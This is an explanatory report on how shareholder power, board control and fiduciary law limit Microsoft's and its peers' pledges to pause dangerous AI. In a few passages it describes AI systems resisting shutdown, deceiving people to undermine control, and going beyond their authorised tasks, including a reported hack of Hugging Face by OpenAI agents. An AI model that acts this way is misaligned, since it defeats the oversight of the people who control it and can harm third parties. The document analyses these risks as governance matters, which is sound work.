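# Shareholder pressure and fiduciary duty as limits on a public company's AI safety pledges

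## Who controls a widely held company, and why does that bear on a safety promise?

A stop pledge is a company's public promise to pause or abandon an artificial intelligence (AI) system that it judges too dangerous. Microsoft has made one, and Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta have published similar policies. All four are listed companies, meaning that anyone can buy their shares on a stock exchange. Stopping work on a valuable product costs shareholders money, and shareholders elect the board that would have to support the decision. The promise's credibility therefore depends on company law and who holds the votes, as well as on the sincerity of the executive who made it.

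### The roles in a corporation

A corporation is a legal person, so it can own assets, sign contracts and owe debts in its own name. Its shareholders elect a board of directors, usually once a year. The directors set the company's broad direction and appoint officers, such as the chief executive and finance chief, who run the business day to day. Directors and officers both owe fiduciary duties, which require them to act with care and loyalty for the corporation and its shareholders. Courts give them considerable discretion in how they do so.

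Shareholders can vote against directors, sell their shares, put resolutions on the annual ballot (most are only advisory) and, in some circumstances, sue. They cannot order the company to build or drop a product, so the officers and, above them, the board decide whether to halt an AI system.

### Microsoft's owners and its board

A widely held company is a listed company in which no person or group has enough votes to control the board. Microsoft is a clear case. Its *Form 10-K* (2026), the company's annual report to the American securities regulator, lists 7,425,545,491 common shares outstanding on 23 July 2026. Each share carries one vote.

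Institutions such as pension funds and fund managers own about 71% of Microsoft's shares, according to MarketBeat's *Microsoft Corporation $MSFT Stock*, a stock-data page from late November 2026. Such pages are rough guides, but institutions clearly own most of the company. A companion MarketBeat page says insiders, meaning directors and senior officers, hold 0.03%. It also lists 315,653,206 shares for State Street, a large manager of index funds, which works out to about 4.3% of the company. Vanguard, another index-fund manager, held 8.95% at the end of 2023, up from 8.62% a year earlier, according to *The Vanguard Group 13D and 13G filings for Microsoft Corporation*. That figure is old, but even a somewhat larger stake would be far from control.

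Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, directly owned 486,763 shares after a sale in September 2026, worth about $244 million and carrying roughly one vote in 15,000. Investors who organise do not hold many more votes. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a campaign statement, describes a human rights resolution filed by a religious order and 55 other shareholders with combined holdings of just over $300 million. That was about 0.008% of the company, which MarketBeat valued at $3.68 trillion.

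Before each annual meeting, a company sends its shareholders a proxy statement, which names the candidates for the board and sets out the other votes. Microsoft filed its statement for the 8 December 2026 meeting on 21 October. *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company nominated Collison, of the payments company Stripe, as a new director. The filing also confirmed that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and Hugh Johnston, who chaired the audit committee, would leave. In November another director, Emma Walmsley, withdrew her candidacy, leaving eleven candidates for eleven seats. Ten are independent, meaning broadly that they have no job with the company and no other material tie to it, and their average tenure is 6.8 years, according to the Chinese news report *微软董事Walmsley放弃2026年连任竞选，董事会规模将缩减至11人* (凤凰网, 2026).

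When an election has as many candidates as seats, shareholders can reject a candidate but cannot choose a different one. Microsoft (2025), which published the rule with its previous year's voting results, requires a candidate to win a majority of the votes cast. The board can also fill a seat between meetings. Microsoft (2026) announced in a May filing that its directors had appointed Carmine Di Sibio to the board. Nadella is both chief executive and chairman of the board that supervises him. *Microsoft Aktie* (2026), a German investors' page, reported that one of the four shareholder resolutions on the December ballot would separate the two posts and that the board recommends voting against all four.

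Microsoft's directors and senior officers own almost none of its stock, but in practice they control the company as long as they keep enough of the large investors content.

### Other ways to divide the votes

Amazon's shares, like Microsoft's, carry one vote each. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, is a very large holder but has nowhere near a majority. Meta and Alphabet have dual-class shares, meaning that one class carries more votes per share than another. The founders' class carries ten votes a share at both companies. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes with a much smaller part of its equity, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half of Alphabet's votes. Anthropic and OpenAI, AI developers founded with safety as a stated purpose, gave bodies other than ordinary investors a say over who sits on the board.

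| Type of control | Companies | Who can replace the directors | Consequence for a stop pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One share, one vote | Microsoft, Amazon | Shareholders at large | The board can keep the pledge while large investors tolerate the cost |
| Founder control through dual-class shares | Meta, Alphabet | The founders | The founders can keep the pledge against the market's wishes, or drop it against everyone's |
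| Mission structure | Anthropic, OpenAI | A trust (Anthropic) or a nonprofit (OpenAI), for most or all seats | A body with a stated mission can back a costly stop, if it is willing to use its power |

Dispersed ownership can weaken a company's promises even when most of its owners are decent people. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a company gives up some profit to behave well. A bidder offers shareholders a premium for their shares, planning to raise profits by behaving badly. Each shareholder might prefer the company to keep behaving well. But a single holding in a widely held company almost never decides the outcome, so the shareholder feels no responsibility for it and accepts the offer. Directors who foresee this adopt the more profitable bad behavior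 themselves to keep their seats. Hart and Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for this tendency of public companies to abandon social commitments under market pressure.

The takeover half of this argument looks weak for Microsoft, since it is hard to see who could raise $3.68 trillion for a hostile bid. But Hart and Zingales also argue that the same result can come about without a bidder, because directors believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value and act on that belief whether or not it is legally correct.

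Hart and Zingales suggest dual-class shares as one defence for a well-meaning founder. These shield a company from its shareholders, but they also make its promises depend on one or two people whom nobody can vote out if they change their minds. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that the pressure for profit at Anthropic and OpenAI comes less from ordinary shareholders than from employees paid in equity and from the large technology companies that supply money and computing power. A mission structure that weakens shareholders would therefore leave that pressure in place.

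### A promise that costs nothing until it falls due

When a company makes a stop pledge, it usually has no system that it would have to stop, so the pledge requires little of it at first. The company immediately gains goodwill from customers, regulators and prospective employees. Keeping the pledge becomes difficult later, perhaps years later, when its engineers have built something both valuable and alarming and rivals may be close behind.

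A company can collect those early benefits whether or not it intends to keep its word, so an outsider learns little from the promise alone. It would help to have some reason to think that the company will still want to stop when stopping is expensive, or that it will have no choice.

The people may also have changed by then. CNA's *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to step down from Microsoft's board* (2026) reported that Hoffman, who joined the board in 2017, will leave it at the 2026 meeting. He had an unusually close view of AI, having co-founded the start-up Inflection AI with Mustafa Suleyman, who later joined Microsoft to lead its consumer AI work. Johnston and Walmsley are also going, so three of the twelve directors whom shareholders elected in December 2025 will be gone a year later. The departures may have nothing to do with AI, and Microsoft said that neither Hoffman nor Walmsley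 left over a disagreement. But a pledge that rests on the convictions of particular directors or executives lasts only as long as they stay, and ordinary turnover like this can remove them.

### The credibility condition

It helps to put the decision in terms of three amounts of money.

- G is the profit that the company forgoes by stopping.
- E is the expected loss that the company itself would bear by going on, that is, the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.
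- L is the penalty for breaking the pledge: lost customers, departing staff, fines, damages.

A company that looks only to its own money will stop only if

**E + L > G**

This is the credibility condition, and only L comes from the pledge. The company would stop without a pledge if E is greater than G, and would continue despite one if E + L is less than G. The pledge changes the decision only when the danger to the company is too small to stop it but the added penalty is large enough to make it stop.

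An example with invented numbers shows how wide the gap can be. A company worth $1,000 billion has built a system that should bring it $60 billion in profit (G = 60). Its engineers put the chance of a disaster at 2%. A disaster would do $200 billion of damage to the company's business and $20,000 billion to everyone else. Breaking the pledge would cost the company $6 billion (L = 6). The result depends on who pays for the harm to outsiders.

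| Who pays for harm to outsiders (amounts in $ billion) | Company's loss in a disaster | E | E + L | Decision when G is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outsiders themselves | 200 | 4 | 10 | Goes on |
| The company, up to its full value | 1,000 | 20 | 26 | Goes on |
| The company's owners, without limit | 20,200 | 404 | 410 | Stops |

In the top row, the company leaves the $20,000 billion harm out of its calculation. The engineers have estimated the harm's probability, but it falls on other people, and E includes only the company's own losses. Economists call such a harm an externality.

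If the law makes the company pay damages, the harm enters E, as the middle row shows. Limited liability caps the amount. Shareholders can lose what they put into their shares, but the victims of a disaster generally cannot claim their houses and savings. Once claims have used up the company's value, further harm costs the owners nothing. The most they can lose is $1,000 billion, and a 2% chance of that loss makes E $20 billion. The bottom row assumes there is no limited liability, so it does not describe real listed companies.

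If the company is liable up to its full value, it would stop only if the chance of disaster exceeded 5.4% (5.4% of $1,000 billion is $54 billion, and L adds the other $6 billion). Counting everyone's losses, the expected damage exceeds the $60 billion profit at a chance of about 0.3%. Customers would presumably gain something from the system too, which would raise that lower figure. Still, over most of the range between 0.3% and 5.4%, the company would continue a project that does more expected harm than good. At a 2% risk, L would have to be more than $40 billion, instead of $6 billion, for the pledge alone to stop the company.

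Shareholders can also push a company to consider harm outside it. State Street and Vanguard hold shares across the whole economy on behalf of savers, so a disaster at one company would damage their other holdings. Suppose that the shareholders in the example also own $5,000 billion of the assets that a disaster would destroy. Even if the company paid no damages, their expected loss would be 2% of $5,200 billion, or $104 billion, and they would be better off if it stopped. But the losses on their other assets don't appear in the company's accounts, and they affect its decision only if such shareholders say what they want and vote for it. Hart and Zingales give a reason to doubt that each will do so.

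The same arithmetic works at Microsoft's real size. Suppose that stopping would cost it a tenth of its $3.68 trillion market value, that the worst outcome of going on is the company's complete ruin, and that breaking the pledge costs nothing. The loss from stopping would be $368 billion, less than three years of profit at the $133.7 billion it earned in its 2026 financial year. Directors who counted only shareholders' money would still go on at any chance of ruin below 10%. In general, if breaking the pledge carries no penalty, such directors would stop only when the chance of ruin exceeded the share of the company's value that stopping would destroy.

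This analysis treats the company as a single decision-maker with a single financial interest, which no company is. At Microsoft, eleven directors and a few officers would make the choice, and they have their own consciences, reputations and wealth to consider. Some might refuse to continue at a 2% risk of catastrophe even if the calculation favored continuing. But the same people would also provide the risk estimate. An officer whose wealth is mostly company stock has a reason to find a lower estimate more convincing, and outsiders will seldom have the information to dispute it.

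## What exactly have Microsoft and its peers promised to stop?

Microsoft's pledges to stop are spread across several statements, and only its written policy commits the company, in its own name, to pause. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its development of AI models, published an essay in November 2025 and made a spoken promise a month later. In September 2026 the company added a draft code of conduct for its models.

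### Suleyman's essay and his December promise

Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, its main supplier of advanced models, barred Microsoft from independently pursuing artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at all tasks). A new agreement that month allowed Microsoft to pursue it alone or with other partners.

*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), published on 6 November, announced a team to build superintelligence, meaning AI that goes far beyond human performance. Suleyman wanted a "humanist" kind that would have limited autonomy and tend to specialise in tasks such as medical diagnosis. He wrote that Microsoft was "not building a superintelligence at any cost, with no limits".

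He did not promise to stop anything specific. The closest he came was saying that people should reject any technology that fails to advance human civilisation. He asked how sure anyone could be of not losing control, and who would judge that, but answered neither question. He also conceded that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster, so a company that accepts limits risks falling behind one that doesn't.

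In December Suleyman went further, telling Bloomberg that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system with the potential to "run away from us". This promise to stop covers development as well as release. But Suleyman runs a division of the company and does not sit on its board. He did not need a board vote to make the promise, and he or a successor could drop it without one. He also did not explain who would judge a system's potential to run away, or how.

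A month before the December remark, Suleyman wrote that nobody he had met, whether developer, safety researcher or policy expert, had a reassuring answer to how to contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. If nobody can rule out a loss of control, every such system has the potential to run away, and the remark, taken literally, means Microsoft should not build one at all. Suleyman would presumably reply that humanist superintelligence is limited enough to avoid the problem. That is easier to accept for a diagnostic tool than for a broader system. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing*, from November 2026, reports that Microsoft is also working on a general-purpose model at the frontier, meaning among the most capable in existence.

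### The written pause clause

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers made voluntary safety commitments in May 2024. Those commitments led to Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which the company revised in February 2026.

Under the current version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company first runs general tests of skills such as reasoning, planning and software engineering as an early warning. If a model shows frontier abilities, Microsoft assesses it more deeply and rates it low, medium, high or critical on each dangerous capability. In cyberattacks, for example, a model rates high if it gives someone of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks. A high or critical rating does not stop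 the project, but Microsoft must add safeguards and test again, aiming to bring the rating down to medium or low. If it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk, it promises to "pause development and deployment" until safeguards are adequate.

Microsoft's pause clause covers training as well as release, but who would invoke it is less clear. Microsoft gives the final decision on deploying a model to the "Executive Officers" responsible for its AI governance program, or to their delegates. For a pause in development, it says only that "we" will pause. The board oversees the framework generally but has no vote on a particular model. The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the framework before the company adopts them, but Microsoft does not identify who adopts them, and nobody outside the company has to agree.

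The framework covers models that Microsoft develops and other companies' models that it fine-tunes heavily (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model). It apparently would not stop Microsoft from selling an unmodified OpenAI model that alarmed Microsoft's staff.

The pause clause survived the 2026 revision word for word, but Microsoft changed a good deal around it.

| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
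|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | The same, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Models it covers | Those that Microsoft builds or expects to be frontier models, and any that took more than 10^26 operations to pre-train | Those that fall under frontier AI laws such as the EU's, California's and New York's, plus heavily fine-tuned models |
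| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After a material change in a released model's risk |
| Review of the framework itself | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Publication of changes | Where Microsoft thinks it appropriate | Within 30 days, for material changes |

The new publication deadline helps outsiders, and the laws that now define the framework's scope also give regulators some power over what developers publish. The change in scope is harder to judge. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Microsoft's old threshold, so the framework probably now covers more large models. But in 2025 Microsoft also included any model that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities, whatever its size. Without that test, a small specialised model may be excluded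 unless it meets a legal definition.

Microsoft sells models of this kind. According to The Indian Express, it claims that its cybersecurity model, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, beats OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra on one security benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. Microsoft is taking some care with the model by giving only a small group of customers access at first. Whether the framework requires that care depends on how the laws classify the model.

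### Loss of control has no threshold

The danger Suleyman described in December is loss of control, which the framework has covered only since its 2026 revision. Microsoft defines it as a model's ability to undermine human control, for instance by deception, so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model once it is in use. The company defines low, medium, high and critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, but not for loss of control. It is still researching how to test models for loss of control before release and how much of the risk to accept.

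The pause clause could still apply, since it covers any risk that Microsoft identifies while carrying out the framework. But the officers would have no agreed threshold to guide their decision, and pausing would mean holding back a valuable system.

Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that the science is young and that such thresholds leave room for different models and contexts. This argument has some merit, since a number chosen in 2025 might have been wrong by 2026, and developers can train a model to do well on a known test. But the company alone decides how to apply the thresholds, and it would lose money by stopping.

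The framework also lets Microsoft consider how much danger a model adds beyond tools people can already get, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. This makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But when one developer releases a more dangerous model, every other developer's next model adds less risk by comparison, which weakens the case for pausing. The overall danger could therefore keep rising even if each company follows its own rule.

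A vague trigger also weakens the credibility condition, because customers and employees can penalise a company for breaking its pledge only if they can tell that it has. If outsiders had a one-in-four chance of recognising the breach, the expected penalty in the earlier example would fall from $6 billion to $1.5 billion. The penalty on discovery would then have to exceed $160 billion, rather than $40 billion, for the pledge alone to stop that company.

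### A code of conduct for the models

On 14 September 2026 Suleyman's division, Microsoft AI, published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) describes it as a training manual for the division's own MAI models. A model must accept attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down. It must stay within its authorised task, and must not expand its own access, hide traces of its actions from human auditors or keep working after its authorisation expires. Business customers and users can adjust other behaviour but cannot override these requirements.

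A model should also fail at a task rather than break a rule to finish it, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. This addresses a known problem, that AI systems sometimes go to dangerous lengths to complete a task. Suleyman had in mind a case from July, when about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* quotes him calling the attack "a warning shot".

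These are rules for the model's behavior. A rule for the company's behavior would be something like "if a model resists shutdown in testing, Microsoft will stop training it", and none of the Code's reported provisions has that form. The difference matters because developers cannot be sure a model will learn what they train it to do. A model that reliably obeys shutdown orders is easier to stop, but somebody still has to give the order. If the training fails and the model resists, what Microsoft will do depends on the pause clause.

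The Code is not yet in use either. Microsoft AI gave the public six weeks to comment and planned a revised version for late 2026, which would guide model development from 2027. No final version appears to have come out by early December. The division wrote the draft and will decide which comments to accept. It has also left room for exceptions. Help Net Security reports that some authorised organisations, such as those in national security and defensive cybersecurity, may need capabilities that ordinary settings do not allow.

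ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that one of Microsoft's consultation questions was how to "continue to accelerate progress" while keeping the necessary safety constraints. The question fairly describes the company's position. CNA's *Microsoft unveils AI models for coding, cybersecurity as it takes on Anthropic* reports that Suleyman called alignment (making AI behave as its developers intend) his top priority at the November event where Microsoft launched a coding model to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

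Suleyman has been more definite about what the industry should do together. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief* that Suleyman called on AI companies to tell responsible third parties how capable their models are. He declined to say whether Microsoft was involved in any upcoming safety pact among the companies. A pact could make a stop pledge easier to keep, because a company gives up less profit by pausing if its rivals pause too. Suleyman also pointed to practical obstacles to placing independent evaluators permanently inside AI companies, such as finding a neutral third party and agreeing on what the evaluators would do.

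### The clauses at Amazon, Google and Meta

The other three companies also have frontier safety frameworks. The table below uses the February 2025 texts from Amazon and Meta and the September 2025 version from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

| Company | What triggers the clause | What the company then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate | It will pause development and deployment |
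| Amazon | A model crosses a critical capability threshold without adequate safeguards | It will not deploy the model |
| Google | A model nears or reaches a critical capability level and available safeguards may not be enough | Its response may include putting deployment or further development on hold |
| Meta | A model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, and safeguards cannot prevent this | It will stop development |

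On paper, Microsoft and Meta promise the most. Amazon's promise concerns deployment, so the company could keep training a dangerous model or studying it internally without breaking the promise. Google says only what it "may" do, which leaves it free to do something else. Meta's promise, like Microsoft's, depends on a comparison with existing tools. Meta's test is arguably stricter, since a model "uniquely" enables an attack only if nothing else could enable it.

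Meta has also revised and renamed its framework, and it released its Muse Spark model under the new version in April 2026. The 2025 wording is best read as a record of what Meta once promised. All four companies wrote their own clauses and can change them.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve such documents, including those of all four companies. They based their 65 criteria on risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

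Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or to specify the capability at which they would pause development. These two gaps matter most for a pledge to stop. The grades measure only documents, though, and the quality of a company's document may not match its behavior. The grades also predate Microsoft's 2026 revision, but that revision would not have closed either gap, because Microsoft's capability thresholds still lead to more safeguards and testing, and a pause depends on a later judgment that the safeguards have failed.

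### Who can say no at Microsoft?

*Who Can Say No?*, a paper from October 2026, proposes a shorter test that requires a named decision owner, a date, a number and a tested stop. Microsoft has published parts of the first three.

The executive officers who approve deployment are the closest thing to a decision owner. Microsoft does not name them in the framework or specify which of them would halt a training run, and it lets them delegate. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission also describes an Office of Responsible AI that staff must notify about sensitive uses, such as those affecting physical safety or human rights. That duty concerns how people use a system and doesn't give the office a veto over building one.

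Microsoft has committed to screening covered models at least every six months, discussing the framework every twelve months, and publishing material changes within 30 days. It has not set a date for finishing its loss-of-control thresholds or a deadline for acting on an alarming test result. Without such a deadline, a company could spend months on further mitigation without having to declare that mitigation had failed.

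The framework's numbers mostly determine which models to test. For example, a third-party model whose training compute is unknown comes under the framework if fine-tuning uses more than a third of 10^25 operations. The autonomy levels come closer to measuring danger. Microsoft rates a model as medium if it can do software tasks that would take a person a few hours, and as high if it can do several days' worth of general work or the vast majority of coding tasks at an expert's level. Its newest coding model may be near the high level, since Microsoft claims that it delivers 98% of the performance of a leading OpenAI model. A high rating leads to further review and safeguards, but Microsoft has published no figure, for autonomy or anything else, at which it would stop, and no probability of disaster that it would refuse to accept.

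Microsoft does not appear to have published a tested procedure for stopping. In a fairly simple test, the responsible officer could order a halt to a real training run without warning the team, and the company could then report how long the halt took and who objected. The test would also need to cover models that customers already have. Microsoft has begun to license its models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that customers can adapt them, The Indian Express reports. An order to pause at Microsoft would not switch off copies that customers run on their own computers.

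## Does the law require directors to put profit before safety?

No American statute requires directors to maximise profit, and courts rarely overrule a board that gives up revenue for a reason connected to the company's own interests. A board that cancels an AI system because a disaster would ruin the company therefore has a stronger legal defence than one that cancels it purely to protect others, even if both boards have read the same safety review.

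### Which state's law applies

American directors owe their duties mainly under the law of the state where their company is incorporated, wherever its offices and customers are. Lawyers call this the internal affairs rule. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington. Amazon was too, until it reincorporated in Delaware in 1996, and Alphabet and Meta also incorporated in Delaware. A company can change states if its shareholders agree, as Tesla's did in 2024 when they voted to leave Delaware for Texas.

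Delaware's courts still matter to Microsoft because so many large companies incorporate there that its judges have decided most of the leading cases. Washington has much less case law on derivative suits, which a shareholder brings on the corporation's behalf, usually against its directors. Washington's courts therefore look to Delaware for guidance, according to vLex's *§ 3.03 The Demand Requirement*, a chapter of a legal handbook. In a case about the technology company F5 Networks, the Washington Supreme Court (2009) adopted Delaware's test for when a shareholder may sue without first asking the board to act. The Ninth Circuit (2018), a federal appeals court, applied that test to Nordstrom, and the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2020) applied it to Zillow.

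Washington borrows from Delaware on how shareholders sue, but that doesn't commit it to everything Delaware's judges have written about a corporation's purpose. According to the handbook, the two states' laws sometimes differ. A Washington judge would probably find a Delaware ruling on corporate purpose persuasive but would not have to follow it.

### What Washington asks of a director

The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 23B.08.300 General standards for directors* (2023) requires a director to act in good faith, with the care that an ordinarily prudent person would use in a similar position, and in a way the director "reasonably believes to be in the best interests of the corporation". Directors may rely on reports from competent officers, employees and outside experts, unless they know something that makes the reliance unwarranted. A director who meets this standard is not liable for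 the decision, whatever the outcome. *RCW 23B.08.420 Standards of conduct for officers* sets the same three requirements for officers who use discretionary authority.

The standard mentions neither profit nor safety. It refers to the "best interests of the corporation", which the statute does not define. In 2007 Washington State legislators tried to clarify the phrase, and their staff described the existing law in two different ways, in documents that do not have the force of law. The House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis HB 1111* (2007) treated the phrase as open to interpretation, and maximising shareholders' wealth as the traditional and most widely accepted view of it. The Senate's *Senate Bill Report SB 5294* (2007) was much stricter, stating that directors must consider only the interests of the corporation and its shareholders.

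A 2007 Washington House bill, *An Act Relating to the duties of corporate directors*, would have let directors weigh the interests of employees and customers, the economy of the state and the nation, and "community and societal considerations". About thirty states had such "constituency statutes" by then, but Washington did not adopt one. The 2023 text of its standard for directors contains no such list and shows no amendment since 1989.

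That failure is weak evidence that Washington directors may not weigh society's interests, though a shareholder suing over a cancelled model would cite it as proof. Legislatures drop bills for many reasons, and the witness for the state bar's corporate law committee opposed the Senate bill partly because it might change nothing. He preferred what he described as Delaware's rule, that directors may consider other groups if the decision has some rationally related benefit for shareholders. Washington has since created a separate form, the social purpose corporation, for businesses that want a wider mission. FindLaw's *Duties of director* reproduces the relevant section, which leaves the duties of directors at ordinary companies unchanged.

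Washington also lets companies protect directors from having to pay damages for careless decisions. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 23B.08.320 Limitation on liability of directors*, a company's articles of incorporation (its founding document) may remove directors' liability for damages, except in cases such as intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law and improper personal benefits. Delaware allows such clauses too, and large listed companies commonly adopt them.

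### Four cases about profit and its limits

Most people who say that companies must maximise profit are thinking of *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919). By 1916 Ford Motor had a surplus of about $112 million and had been paying large special dividends. Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the shares, stopped these dividends. He wanted to build a huge new plant and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, and he said publicly that he wished to spread the benefits of his industrial system to as many people as possible. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10% of the company and were building a rival car business, wanted the dividends to continue.

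Michigan's Supreme Court wrote that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit, and that directors may not make the benefit of others their main purpose. It ordered Ford Motor Company to pay a dividend of about $19 million. But it let Henry Ford build the plant, explaining that judges are not business experts, so he kept much of his control over how the company spent its money.

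A minority shareholder lost entirely in *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968). Philip Wrigley owned about 80% of the Chicago Cubs and refused to put lights in their stadium, though every other major league baseball team played night games at home. William Shlensky alleged that the refusal lost the team money, and that Wrigley's real reasons were a belief that baseball was a daytime sport and a concern for the neighbourhood. The Illinois appeals court dismissed the case because Shlensky had shown no fraud, illegality or conflict of interest. The court added that a declining neighbourhood might in the long run hurt attendance and the value of the stadium. The judges came up with this business reason themselves, and Wrigley never had to prove that he believed it.

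The directors in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) were more outspoken. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled Craigslist, which published most of its classified advertisements free. eBay owned 28.4% of the company and had started a competing site. The two men adopted a "poison pill", a device that dilutes anyone who buys too many shares, and defended it as protection for Craigslist's culture of public service. A Delaware judge struck it down, writing that he could not accept a policy that openly aimed not to maximise the company's economic value for its stockholders. He also cancelled a share issue that had diluted eBay's stake. The free advertisements were never at issue. The case matters for Meta and Alphabet because it shows that founders whom nobody can outvote still owe duties to minority stockholders.

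Directors have much less discretion when a company is being sold, as *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986) shows. Revlon's board was resisting the buyer Ronald Perelman and favoured another bidder, Forstmann Little. It gave Forstmann an option to buy valuable divisions cheaply, partly in return for a promise to support the price of Revlon notes whose holders were threatening to sue. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that once a sale of the company had become inevitable, the directors had to get the best price for stockholders and could not favour a bidder to help the noteholders. Many legislatures disliked this result, and Perkins Coie's *Who Is Your Constituency* explains that constituency statutes sought to soften it by letting boards consider employees, communities and long-term value.

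Cancelling a model is not a sale of the company, so *Revlon* would not apply to it. But suppose the board later decides to sell the whole company for cash. One bidder offers $100 a share and plans to release the model, while another offers $95 and promises to keep it unreleased. Under *Revlon*, the board would have great difficulty accepting the lower bid. It could refuse to sell, which Delaware law generally allows, and Washington's courts might not follow *Revlon* closely. Microsoft's size makes such a sale unlikely, but a sale could end a smaller developer's pledge.

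### How the business judgment rule works

Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that a board's decision should stand if the directors were informed, disinterested and acting in good faith. A shareholder can try to rebut this presumption in several ways, and must succeed before a judge will consider whether the decision was sensible.

The directors must have made a decision. Choosing to do nothing counts, as Wrigley's refusal did, but neglect doesn't. They must also have no personal interest that conflicts with the company's. If a director owned a large part of a rival developer and voted to cancel Microsoft's best model, the presumption would not protect her vote.

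Directors must also have informed themselves. In Delaware, a shareholder who claims they did not must show gross negligence, a failure well beyond an ordinary mistake. Washington may be a little stricter. According to vLex's *§ 3.05 The Business Judgment Rule*, its courts defer to directors unless there is evidence of "fraud, dishonesty, or incompetence", and incompetence includes a failure to use proper care, skill and diligence. A law review comment by Richins notes that the state's Supreme Court has suggested, in remarks that did not decide a case, that ordinary care is part of the rule. Richins thinks this misreads the statute, which sets out how directors should behave and was not meant to make them liable for negligent decisions. Until the court settles the point, a careful Washington board would assume that it needs a better record than a Delaware board does.

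The last two requirements are good faith, meaning an honest belief that the decision serves the corporation, and some rational purpose. The second is very easy to meet, because a judge who thinks the decision foolish will still let it stand if a reasonable person could have seen a benefit to the company. A shareholder who overcomes the presumption can still lose. In Delaware, for instance, the directors can then win by proving that their decision was fair.

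Microsoft lost an early court ruling over the quality of an investigation into a broken promise. In 2009 it settled a European antitrust case by promising to offer Windows users a choice of web browsers. It then left the choice screen out of at least 15 million installations, and the European Union fined it $732.2 million. A shareholder asked the board to sue those responsible. The board refused after a committee interviewed 36 people, all of them Microsoft employees, executives or directors.

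In *Barovic ex rel. Microsoft Corp. v. Ballmer*, Judge Coughenour (2014) let the shareholders' suit continue because the committee had not tried to speak to any of the European officials who investigated the breach, which raised a reasonable doubt that the board's refusal deserved protection. He assessed how the board had investigated and left open whether its conclusion was right. Law360's *Barovic v. Ballmer et al* (2014) records that Microsoft settled in 2015, agreeing to reforms that included spending up to $42 million on an antitrust compliance office.

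### What do the cases prove?

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, has long argued that the legal purpose of an ordinary corporation is to serve its stockholders' welfare. In *The Dangers of Denial* (2015), he accepted that directors have wide discretion and may treat workers or customers well, but only as a means to that end. He thought commentators who deny this mislead the public into expecting restraint from directors, even though only stockholders can elect them.

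Lynn Stout, a corporate law scholar, argued in *Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford* (2008) that the court didn't need the famous sentence about profit to reach its result. She read the case as being about a controlling shareholder who mistreated minority shareholders, and argued that modern courts let directors pursue almost any goal they can describe as good for the company in the long run. Einer Elhauge of Harvard made a stronger claim in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest* (2005), arguing that the law gives managers discretion to sacrifice some profit, and that this is desirable because managers respond to moral and social pressure that dispersed shareholders hardly feel.

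Each side can explain all four cases.

| Case | If shareholders' welfare is the legal end | If directors' discretion is what counts |
|---|---|---|
| *Dodge v. Ford* | Ford lost the dividend because he said that he was running the company for others | Ford was starving a minority of cash, and the court still let him build |
| *Shlensky v. Wrigley* | The court found a way in which the decision might benefit shareholders | Wrigley did not have to show that it would |
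| *eBay v. Newmark* | Directors may not openly reject stockholder value as their aim | The controllers were squeezing a minority owner, and nobody touched their unprofitable service |
| *Revlon* | Other groups matter only if stockholders benefit | The strict duty begins with a sale, so directors must have more freedom before it |

Strine describes what judges write more accurately, and more recent Delaware law supports him, including *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), which held that directors need not protect shareholders' investments in other companies. Stout and Elhauge are more accurate about what happens to directors. In the cases where directors lost, they had not only been generous but had also withheld cash from minority shareholders, diluted their stakes, or protected themselves from angry creditors. It is hard to find an American court that has forced a listed company with no such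 conflict to sell a product that its board thought too dangerous.

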